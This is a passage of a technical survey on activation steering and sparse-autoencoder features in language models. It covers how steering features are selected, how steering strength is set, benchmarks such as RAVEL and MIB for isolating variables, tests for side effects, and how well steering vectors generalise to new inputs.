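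The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the highest feature value at that point. They then take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. If steering makes a listed token the top-ranked token and gives it a probability of 0.8, the score is close to 0.8.

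Two features of Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it, low and medium strengths had no relevant effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they steered with it at a suitable strength, the model continued the opening "She saw" into a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. At a higher strength, it only repeated "hair".

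The pattern also held across a broader sample of 100 features from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Features in between often scored low on both. A few features scored high on both, but they tended to produce words that accompany the concept, as when a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

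Arad and colleagues measured the benefit of selection by counting the listed tokens in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Features from later layers averaged about 0.8, so selecting by output score improves on simply choosing a late layer. However, this measure favours the output score because both count tokens from the same list.

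A test with an independent judge is more convincing. Arad and colleagues took the concepts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Compared with their own run without selection, the overall steering score, which runs from 0 to 2, rose from 0.293 to 0.546 (86 per cent) at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21 per cent) at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement in their abstract is relative to the lower scores in the original benchmark. The average after selection also covers only the features that passed, so it remains unclear what to do about a concept whose feature failed.

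A feature's statistical link to the wanted behaviour is not enough to show that it is the best one to steer with either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal. Part of the reason may be feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Features that closely resembled the direction of a linear probe tended to steer about equally well, so a ranking that keeps one and drops its neighbours can miss useful features.

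### Whether interpretable features steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs whose features are easier for people to understand are also better for steering. They used 90 SAEs for three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs had five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

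For the interpretability score, a language model wrote a description of a feature from example texts and then predicted which new texts would activate it. A judge rated steered replies to produce the steering score. The researchers then checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the more interpretable one also steered better. The two rankings agreed in roughly 65 per cent of the pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.298 (1 means agreement in every pair, −1 means disagreement in every pair and 0 means no association). The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54, and absent among those with the largest number of active features.

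Wang and colleagues suspected that poor features were obscuring the relationship, so they selected features by how much each one changed the model's confidence. They measured confidence over the k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

A low C means the model concentrates its probability on those tokens. The selection method amplifies one feature, computes the change in C, and favours features that raise or lower C by a large amount. It does not check whether the output moves towards the feature's concept.

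| Average steering score (0 to 2) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports an average improvement over the output score of 52.5 per cent, but these averages correspond to improvements of 41, 37 and 13 per cent. They may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

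After feature selection, interpretability no longer predicted how much an SAE's steering score improved (τ = −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. Their test does not quite establish this, because it measures each SAE's percentage gain over its own starting score. An SAE that steers badly at first can easily show a large percentage gain even if its selected features are still worse than another SAE's. The weak association between interpretability and steering before selection is better supported, and it is reason enough to test a feature's effect on the output before relying on its description.

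### Layer and site

The best layer for steering depends on the type of direction or feature used. Output features are concentrated in late layers, but difference in means and ReFT-r1 had a larger advantage over SAE features at the earlier of the two layers that Wu and colleagues tested in each model. A vector added late affects only the few layers after it, which limits both the disruption it can cause and the model's ability to work the concept into a sentence.

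Most methods change the residual stream. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, instead change attention queries, the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head reads from. A head's output is a weighted average of information already in the text, and changing a query changes the weights. Adding a vector to the residual stream can also introduce information that isn't in the text.

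Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas train an SAE for the queries of each attention head and average the feature values of examples with the wanted property. To steer the model, they move the current feature values towards that average in small steps and away from the averages for other properties. One task was to find a path through a grid, where a program can check whether the path is valid and whether it is short or keeps away from walls. At the same nominal strength, changes to the residual stream disturbed later activations 10 to 100 times as much as changes to queries. That comparison is not entirely fair, since the same nominal strength may not produce equally large changes at both sites. A plot of success against strength is more informative. They found that query steering achieved comparable success with a much smaller shift in the model's next-token probabilities.

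### Why strength trades the concept against coherence

Choosing a steering strength requires a measure that reflects both how well the steering works and how much it damages the reply. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, a language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A fluent reply that strongly expresses the concept but only partly follows the instruction gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. If it ignores the instruction, it gets 0.

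Increasing the steering strength steadily lowered the instruction score for every method. The concept score mostly kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, presumably because the text had become too degraded to express the concept.

Geometry explains much of this. A transformer rescales activations before using them to predict the next token, so the proportions of their components matter more than their total length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector points at right angles to it. At a strength of 10, the two contribute equally. At a strength of 100, the original activation contributes only about a tenth as much as the vector. The later layers then receive nearly the same input whatever the user asked, which leaves the model little information about the question to use in its answer.

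The usual form of steering makes the problem worse because it adds the vector at every token, including those the model has just written. The push towards "hair" stays just as strong after the model has written the word, which would explain why the model keeps repeating it.

The best strength also differs from concept to concept. Wu and colleagues multiplied the highest activation found for each concept by 14 different factors and generated replies to ten instructions with each factor. They used five instructions to choose the factor and the other five to evaluate it. If they had used the same instructions for both, the score would partly reflect luck in the search. But steering is attractive partly because it is convenient, and a search of this size for every vector makes it less convenient.

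### Training the strength and steering only the prompt

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They learn the strength α together with the direction v instead of searching for it afterwards, and they apply the vector to only a few prompt tokens.

Learning both is difficult because the model only receives their product. One training step changes it by

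Δ(αv) = (Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

If one of these terms is far larger than the others, training becomes unstable or effectively learns only the strength or only the direction. Bao and colleagues find that as the number of entries in the activation, n, becomes very large, all three terms stay at a moderate size if the learning rates of α and v vary inversely. The entries of v should start at about 1/√n in size, and α should start at β√n, where β is a tuned constant. For an activation with 2,500 entries, this makes the entries of v about 0.02 and α equal to 50β. The entries of their product are initially about β, whatever the size of the model.

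In tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 32B, the best results came with β above 1 and a higher learning rate for the strength than for the direction. The researcher still has to tune these settings, but only once for each layer of a model. For every later vector at that layer, training sets the strength from that vector's examples.

The second change applies the vector only to the first p and last s tokens of the prompt, and the model then writes its reply without further intervention. Steering can still work because each new token draws information from the altered prompt tokens through attention. A vector made for the whole text cannot simply be reused at these positions, because the two kinds of steering work differently and have different best directions.

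Bao and colleagues compared locations on ten concepts for each model. The table gives the overall score, with the concept score in brackets. Both scores range from 0 to 2, and each is the best from a grid of training settings.

| Tokens changed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
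| First four of the prompt | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |
| First four and last four | 0.69 (0.85) | 0.89 (1.09) | 1.13 (1.30) |

Steering the whole prompt made the concept most present in the output but gave the lowest overall score in all three models. Steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best balance, although the differences from steering eight tokens were too small to mean much with ten concepts. The advantage of steering four tokens over steering both the prompt and the reply was clearest in the largest model.

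Steering only the prompt also preserved much more of the models' reasoning ability. On a short set of arithmetic word problems, Gemma 2 9B answered 93 per cent correctly without steering. Its accuracy fell to 8.6 per cent when Bao and colleagues steered both the prompt and the reply, and to 68.4 per cent when they steered four prompt tokens. The loss is still considerable, and training requires examples of the desired replies, which difference in means does not need.

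Steering only four tokens can also be too little in a long prompt. The arithmetic prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, while those in the comparison of locations were roughly 13 to 21. On the arithmetic prompts, prompt-only vectors in Gemma 2 9B had an overall steering score of 0.49, compared with 0.64 for steering the whole text. In Qwen 2.5 32B, prompt-only vectors scored higher, at 1.04 compared with 0.75, so the larger model seems better able to carry the concept from a few altered tokens through a long text.

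## Testing whether only the intended variable changes

Bao and colleagues would not have noticed that steering damaged a model's arithmetic if they had not tested it. An edit could disturb more variables than anyone can check, so the most exact measurements come from tasks in which the other variables are few and known in advance.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds such a task from entities that have several attributes each. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. The benchmark also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Some prompts are completed by an attribute, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and others only mention the entity, such as "Tokyo is a large city".

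Suppose the target variable is the country, the base is Paris and the source is Tokyo. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the activation at the last token of the city's name. They then run it on a question about which country Paris is in, replacing the part of the activation that supposedly holds the country with the same part of the recorded Tokyo activation. The answer should change from France to Japan. They repeat the replacement with a question about the language spoken in Paris, and the answer should still be French.

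| Edit | Country of Paris | Language of Paris | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the country | Japan | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies everything about Tokyo | Japan | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Has no effect | France | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Cause score is the share of interventions that change the target attribute to the source's value. The Iso score is the share that leave another attribute at the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two:

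Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

If a country edit succeeds on 80 per cent of country questions and leaves 40 per cent of language answers and 80 per cent of timezone answers intact, Iso is 60 per cent and Disentangle is 70 per cent. As the table shows, an edit that does nothing can score 50 per cent on Disentangle, so that score is not a sign of partial success.

### How well each method separates attributes

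Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B, using entities and prompts for which the model answered correctly about 94 to 97 per cent of the time. All the methods changed the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, but chose what to change differently. Principal component analysis (PCA) and the SAE found directions without labels, and a classifier then selected those that best predicted the attribute. A probe-based method searched for a subspace whose removal would stop a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. Differential binary masking (DBM) selected individual neurons and, like DAS, was trained on the model's answers after an interchange.

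DAS rewards a subspace only for changing its target, so nothing in its training discourages it from changing the language along with the country. Multi-task DAS adds a penalty for each of the other attributes:

L = L_Cause + (1 / (k − 1)) Σ L_Iso

Here k is the number of attributes, and each L_Iso is large when the interchange changes the answer to a question about an attribute that should have stayed the same. The table gives the results, as percentages, for entities that were not used to train the methods.

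| Method | Cause, cities | Iso, cities | Disentangle, cities | Disentangle, all entity types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| Linear probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Selected neurons (DBM) | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |

DAS was the best at changing attributes but isolated them poorly. Its subspace for the country changed the country in 83.8 per cent of cases but left the other attributes alone in only 30.1 per cent. Multi-task DAS left the other attributes alone in 82.7 per cent of cases but changed the country in 65.6 per cent, 18 points less than DAS.

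The SAE's high Iso score is misleading because editing its features often had little effect. Editing its language features left other attributes unchanged in 91.8 per cent of cases, but changed the language in only 5 per cent. Averaged over all entity types, PCA, the SAE and the probe scored no better than an edit that does nothing. The SAE was small by later standards, with 16,384 features, and its imperfect reconstruction also altered the activation, so the result is stronger evidence about this SAE than about dictionary features in general.

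On verbs it had not seen, even multi-task DAS changed the target attribute, such as the past tense, in only 8.8 per cent of cases. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, so a researcher can trade one for the other by changing the subspace's rank. The layer also matters, and when the target attribute was a city's country, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

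The example of Paris and Tokyo is one of the hardest cases. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude, whereas language and continent were separable. The methods may have failed to find separate variables that exist. Or the model may partly work out a city's language from its country, in which case changing the country should also change the language. The Iso score counts the change of language as an error either way. It even requires Paris to stay in Europe after its country has become Japan, although a country determines its continent. A low Iso score therefore shows that an edit has wider effects, but it doesn't show whether the edit changed the wrong variable or changed the right one, which then affected other attributes.

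### The causal-variable track of MIB

*MIB* extends this kind of test to more tasks and models. Its causal-variable track includes the carry in addition problems, the position and label of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL. One set of multiple-choice questions is about the colours of objects and the other is about school science. In another task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The other models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

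Most tasks are scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so how well the score measures isolation depends on which input pairs are used. Half of the city pairs ask about an attribute other than the target, so the edit should leave the answer unchanged. Some multiple-choice pairs differ in both the position of the correct option and the option labels, which exposes an edit that copies the label along with the position.

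*MIB* compares DAS with neurons, principal components and SAE features, using a learned mask to choose which neurons, components or features to include. Muratore and Mathis add a random subspace of the same rank as the DAS subspace. The table shows the IIA, in per cent, at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Part of the activation exchanged | Option position | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
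| DAS subspace | 93 | 85 | 67 | 70 |
| Selected neurons | 84 | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 81 | 70 | 53 | 56 |
| Selected SAE features | 65 | 72 | 56 | 59 |
| Whole activation | 77 | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| Random subspace | 33 | 62 | 51 | 55 |

SAE features were about as good as neurons for continent and language, but clearly worse for option position and country. On the three city attributes, they scored 4 to 10 points higher than the random subspace in Gemma. In Llama, their best score for language was 57 per cent, the same as for a random subspace. DAS scored at least 13 points higher than the random subspace on every city attribute in both models.

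The comparison favours DAS because only DAS uses the expected answers to construct its directions, while the SAE learns its features without information about the task. *MIB* therefore treats DAS as a target for methods without such supervision. The results are good evidence against using these SAEs to set a variable that researchers can already name, but they don't test whether SAEs help to discover variables that nobody has thought of.

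A single IIA also does not show success and isolation separately, as RAVEL does. A score of 67 per cent for the country could mean that the edit changed the country only 34 per cent of the time and never disturbed another attribute, or that it always changed the country but disturbed the other attributes 66 per cent of the time.

The errors are easier to see in the multiple-choice task. Muratore and Mathis examined 44 pairs in which copying the source's position and copying its label lead to different answers. With DAS, Gemma chose the option at the source's position, as intended, in 77.3 per cent of pairs and the source's label in 5.3 per cent. It chose that label in 6.8 per cent without any edit, so DAS apparently didn't transfer the label. Copying the whole activation led Gemma to choose the source's position in only 45.5 per cent of pairs and the source's label in 13.6 per cent.

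*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two later entries from one team that extend DAS and improve on its scores for cities. The simpler one applies a nonlinear function, tanh, to the rotated activation during the search. In Llama, it raised the best-layer scores from 83 to 89 per cent for continent, from 64 to 79 for country and from 70 to 79 for language. On the carry, it did no better than DAS. The second extension adds a small neural network during training and performed about the same.

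The gain is large for country, one of the attributes that earlier methods struggled to isolate. However, the added flexibility raises the same doubt as *HyperDAS*, and Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the model itself contains the variable. The untrained-network baseline would be one such control.

### Effects outside the expected answers

Tests with a fixed list of attributes can miss an edit that damages something else. One remedy is to compare the model's whole output distribution before and after the edit. For multiple-choice questions, Muratore and Mathis remove the option labels from both distributions, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and calculate the total variation distance:

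TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

If the remaining probability was split 60 to 40 between two words and is now split 30 to 70, the distance is 0.3. For the carry, they instead measure how much probability stays on the two candidate sums. After an edit, 0.29 of it stayed there with their usual training objective, and 0.66 with an alternative that rewards keeping it there.

Open-ended use has no complete list of expected answers, so researchers run the steered model on benchmarks for behaviours other than the intended one. Anthropic did this in 2024 with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. Its researchers added each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured general knowledge, medical question answering, nine forms of social bias, and opinions on abortion and immigration.

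Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed relatively little for all 29 features at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. A common range is useful because it avoids a separate search for each feature, but this one comes from one model and one SAE. A stable MMLU score also didn't guarantee that only the intended variable changed. Within this range, raising a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age bias.

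Political opinions showed the same pattern. Moving a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. It also increased the selection of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, whereas a feature about immigration increased it by only 3.9 per cent. The two opinions may be correlated in the model, as country and language are, but that doesn't help someone who wants to change only one of them.

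In more favourable cases, the study found that steering with a feature for neutrality or one for multiple perspectives reduced bias scores on all nine dimensions. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent while maintaining accuracy on the bias benchmark. The researchers estimated these effects from ten sampled answers to each multiple-choice question, so small differences are uncertain. They steered the user's question as well as the reply, which may have changed how the model understood the question.

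*SteeringSafety* (2025) examines how the choice of layer and strength affects such entanglement, meaning unintended changes in behaviours other than the one steered. The experiments steered refusal, hallucination and bias in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The standard procedure first runs the steered model on ordinary instructions and compares its next-token probabilities with those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

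KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

One filter rejects every combination of layer and strength with an average divergence above 0.1. For a choice between two tokens, a shift from 50:50 to 70:30 gives a divergence of about 0.09, which is just under the limit. Without this filter, steering became more effective for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. A researcher who reports only the most effective setting is therefore likely to have chosen one with large side effects.

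Conditional steering, which intervenes only when an input meets a condition, gave a better balance between effectiveness and entanglement. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of the filtered version. It did not eliminate entanglement, and it cannot help much when the side effect occurs on the same inputs as the intended change, as when one question about a politician brings out two opinions.

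### A protocol for testing isolation

Any large enough change to an activation will affect the output, so the first comparison should be with random directions. The researcher draws a random vector, scales it to the length of the steering vector, and adds it at the same layer and tokens. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the steering vector is typically about 1/√2500, or 0.02. The random vector therefore changes the activation by the same amount as the steering vector but has almost no component in the direction that represents the concept.

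A single random vector may be unusual, so the researcher should draw several. If the real direction were no different from 19 random ones, it would have the largest effect only 1 time in 20. The same comparison helps to interpret side effects. Suppose steering raises an age bias score by 13 points. If the random vectors change the score by at most 2 points, the increase is specific to the direction, but if they often change it by 10 or 15, general disturbance is enough to explain the increase.

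*Angular Steering* (2025) tests a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. As a control, it also tests rotation in a plane made from two random directions. This had little or no steering effect on five of six models, but the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed erratically as the angle varied. Testing only one of the other five would have suggested that random rotations are harmless.

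A random subspace of the same rank is not a sufficient control for an interchange, because it may change the base activation much less than a DAS subspace does. A random subspace with 16 of 2,304 dimensions contains on average 1/144 of the squared difference between the base and source activations, so the edit is about a twelfth as long as the full difference. Researchers should therefore scale the random edit to the length of the DAS edit. Principal components are a harder comparison, since later layers are more likely to respond to directions in which activations normally vary. Muratore and Mathis's controller worked far better with principal components than with a random subspace, so beating a random subspace alone is weak evidence that a method has found the right variable.

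The next step is to list attributes that should stay the same, some closely related to the target and some unrelated. If the target is a city's country, these might be the city's language, its latitude and the past tense of a verb. The researcher should decide beforehand which other attributes should change as a result of the edit. If the continent should change with the country, the correct continent for Paris after the swap is Asia, and an unchanged continent counts as an error.

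General tests come next, at the same strength and on the same tokens as the intended use. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides 15 metrics covering the target effect, language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. A broad set is necessary because earlier benchmarks are narrower. According to the paper's survey, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues checks only instruction following and fluency for side effects, while *SteeringSafety* concentrates on safety. Safety tests are useful even when the target is harmless, because steering could circumvent behaviour that a model acquired in alignment training, as *From Weights to Activations* points out.

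Finally, the report should give results for individual attributes and kinds of input as well as the mean. For example, DAS reached 91.7 per cent for the option position when Muratore and Mathis retrained it, but this is an average over three kinds of question pairs. DAS was right for every pair in which only the position differed, but for only 85.6 per cent of pairs in which the labels also differed. Opposite side effects can also cancel out, so an average change of zero can come from a rise of 20 points on half of the prompts and a fall of 20 on the rest.

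Recording success and isolation together for each case also helps, because how often an edit achieves both can't be calculated from two separate averages. If an edit changes the country in 65.6 per cent of cases and preserves the language in 82.7 per cent, it could do both in anywhere from 48.3 to 65.6 per cent of cases. That joint share is the relevant success rate for someone who wants to change only the country.

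## Testing whether the control holds on new inputs

An edit that changes only a city's country is of limited use if it works only for the cities and sentences used to make it. New inputs can differ from these in at least four ways, and an edit can work despite one kind of difference but fail because of another.

Suppose a researcher has learned a direction for grammatical number from sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is". The easiest test uses held-out examples of the same template, such as "The boy near the window is". A harder test changes the wording, for instance by putting an instruction before the sentence. The researcher can also test a new domain or language, such as legal text or the Italian "L'uomo vicino alla tavola è". Another test is long free generation, in which the model writes many sentences under the intervention and its output becomes part of its input.

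### Held-out examples

Early studies of concept directions mostly reported average effects on examples like those in the training data. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each input separately. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions, many of them about a model's personality or opinions. In each question, only one answer shows the behaviour being steered. They computed the steering vector from 40 per cent of the questions, as the difference between the mean activations at the two kinds of answer, and tested it on another 50 per cent.

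Their measure compares the scores (logits) that the model gives to the two answers:

m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

At m = 0 the two answers are equally probable, and at m = 2 the wanted answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the other. Tan and colleagues added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of m. The vector promotes the behaviour if the slope is positive and suppresses it if the slope is negative.

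The slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the questions had a negative slope. An average can hide this. If the slope is 3 for the half of the questions where the wanted answer is option B and −1 for the half where it is option A, the mean slope is 1, which looks like success even though steering shifts half of the answers the wrong way.

Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind. Some vectors steered the model better towards A and others towards B, even though the researchers had shuffled the options so that the wanted answer was A as often as B. Many also worked better towards "Yes" than "No". Because the shuffling had balanced the training data, these biases lay in how the model responded to the vector. They explained much of the variation between questions in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

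Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 questions to make each vector and 500 to test it. Steering lowered m for about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3 per cent in the best set to 50 per cent in the worst. A vector that lowers m half the time gives no control over the direction of the change, but a failure rate of 3 per cent is good enough for many purposes. These figures count every decrease in m, however small, so they include questions on which the model gave the same answer as before.

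Collecting more examples would not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between samples, but with 200 to 500 examples their cosine similarity exceeded 0.99. The vectors in the main test were therefore already stable, yet a third of the questions still moved the wrong way.

### New wording

Tan and colleagues next put instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour before the questions, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation). In the simpler cases, they made the vector from prompts without instructions and tested it on prompts with a user instruction. In the harder cases, they made the vector from prompts whose system instruction encouraged the behaviour and tested it on prompts whose user instruction discouraged it, or the other way round.

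Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work well on the new ones. Across the sets of questions, the rank correlation between slopes on the original and new prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation compares only the order of the slopes, so it would still be 1 if every slope fell by half. The average effect was weaker on the new prompts, particularly in Qwen, and some vectors did much worse than their original slopes suggested.

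Tan and colleagues measured the loss by dividing the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector made from the new prompts themselves. If the transferred vector has a slope of 1.5 and the vector made from the new prompts has a slope of 2, the transferred vector keeps 75 per cent of the effect. This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both kinds of prompt, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between the ratio and the difference in behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

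Braun and colleagues changed the wording of the training prompts and kept the test prompts fixed. They compared seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer and whether an instruction or five worked examples came before the question. All seven produced vectors with a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. But the vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. An almost unrelated vector may therefore work about as well as a successful one, so a successful vector is not necessarily the only direction that controls a behaviour.

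Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, so they tested new instructions and prompt formats but not new tasks. Tests of the Boundless DAS alignments in Alpaca also kept the task the same, and the alignments mostly held with irrelevant text added and with different answer words.

### New languages and text collections

Switching the input to another language changes nearly every word but can leave the variable intact. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used such switches to test one-dimensional DAS subspaces in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, covering three constructions in up to fifteen languages.

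| Construction | Sentence | Choice the model has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / men near the cabinet | is / are |
| Gender of a pronoun | James / Mary lied because | he / she |
| Missing object | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop |

For each language and construction, the researchers learned a direction at every layer and position, then used it in the other languages. When they tested a direction learned from English on Italian, both the base and the source were Italian sentences, so only the direction came from English, and the value along it came from the Italian source. The score compared the rise in the probability of the source's word with the fall in the probability of the base's word.

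Two controls tested whether the direction does more than disturb the model. One kept the sentences but replaced "is" and "are" with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", which the direction should not affect. The other applied each direction to the other two constructions; for example, a direction for number should not affect pronouns. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect in either control for every construction, model and position tested. Transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls.

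A simpler explanation would be that the direction links translations of particular words, since the templates have nearly the same content in each language. To test this, Boguraev and colleagues replaced answer words such as "is" and "are" with other grammatical words, such as "has" and "have". The directions for number still worked significantly better than in the controls. For the missing object, the effects had the expected sign, but most of the differences from the unrelated-word control were not significant.

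Transfer was weaker between languages that differed more in syntax, for all three constructions and at every position. Languages that resembled many others tended to give and receive more transfer, although these correlations rest on only 7 to 13 languages. The amount of training text in a language, which the researchers could estimate for one model, predicted little except in the pronoun task.

The directions transfer less well between constructions than between languages. Number, gender and missing objects are unrelated, so little transfer between them is the desired result. Boguraev and colleagues note that directions did transfer between related constructions in earlier work on English sentences with missing elements. All the sentences in the multilingual study came from short templates, so transfer between languages was not tested on natural text.

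Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, instead controlled which language the model writes in. The direction came from 20,000 pairs of sentences in United Nations documents for each pair of languages. Srivastav computed the principal components of the activations and chose the one that best separated the two languages. The tests used prompts from FLORES-200, a different collection of translated sentences, so they involved a change of domain. The intervention was

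h_new = h + αΔd

where d is the direction and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it. With α = 1, the activation moves by about the distance that normally separates English from Chinese.

In Qwen 3.5 2B, steering an English prompt towards Chinese at layer 18 with α = 5 produced replies in which 99.4 per cent of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for random vectors of equal length. Steering a Chinese prompt towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while random vectors reduced it only to 86.6 per cent. The control is therefore highly specific to the steering vector in this model, although α = 5 moves the activation five times the normal distance between the languages. The figures come from a sweep over layers and strengths, so a setting chosen in advance might do worse.

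Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share a script. At the best setting, the classifier gave Spanish a probability of 1.000. The effective layers were 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 for English to Spanish, compared with 17 to 23 for English to Chinese. Steering worked in Llama 3.2 1B too, but the effect was less specific, because random vectors caused some changes of language in the late layers. In both models, steering the final layer tended to produce repetitive text.

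Srivastav also removed the component along d instead of adding to it. Qwen kept writing Chinese when the component was removed at early and middle layers. The share of Chinese characters fell only at the final layer, to 17.6 per cent. Adding along d is therefore enough to change the language at many layers, but most of those layers also carry the language information in other ways.

Srivastav concludes that steering changes the language of a reply but preserves its meaning, even when the reply is a refusal to help. The evidence is a set of sample replies, and some of them contradict this conclusion. When asked in Chinese about Bob Dylan and the Nobel committee, the unsteered model correctly said that Dylan had won the 2016 prize. With steering at layer 18, it replied in fluent English that he had never won it. Before anyone could rely on the axis in a product, a study would have to score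 the content of the replies as well as their language.

### Long free generation

These four studies cover the first three kinds of generalization to different degrees, but none of them covers the fourth.

| Study | Held-out examples | New wording | New language or domain | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Yes | Instructions for or against the behaviour | No | One answer |
| Braun and colleagues | Yes | Different formats for training and test | No | One answer |
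| Boguraev and colleagues | Yes | New answer words | Up to fifteen languages | Next word |
| Srivastav | Yes | Four prompt formats | New text collection, two language pairs | Short reply |

Srivastav's sample replies break off after a sentence or two. That is long enough to identify the language and detect some repetition, but a longer reply gives the model many more chances to make an error. If each new token carried an independent 1 per cent risk of starting a loop, 18 per cent of replies would start looping within 20 tokens and 99 per cent within 500. The real risks are not independent, and they may well fall as a reply continues, because a paragraph already written in Chinese makes further Chinese much more likely, with or without the vector.

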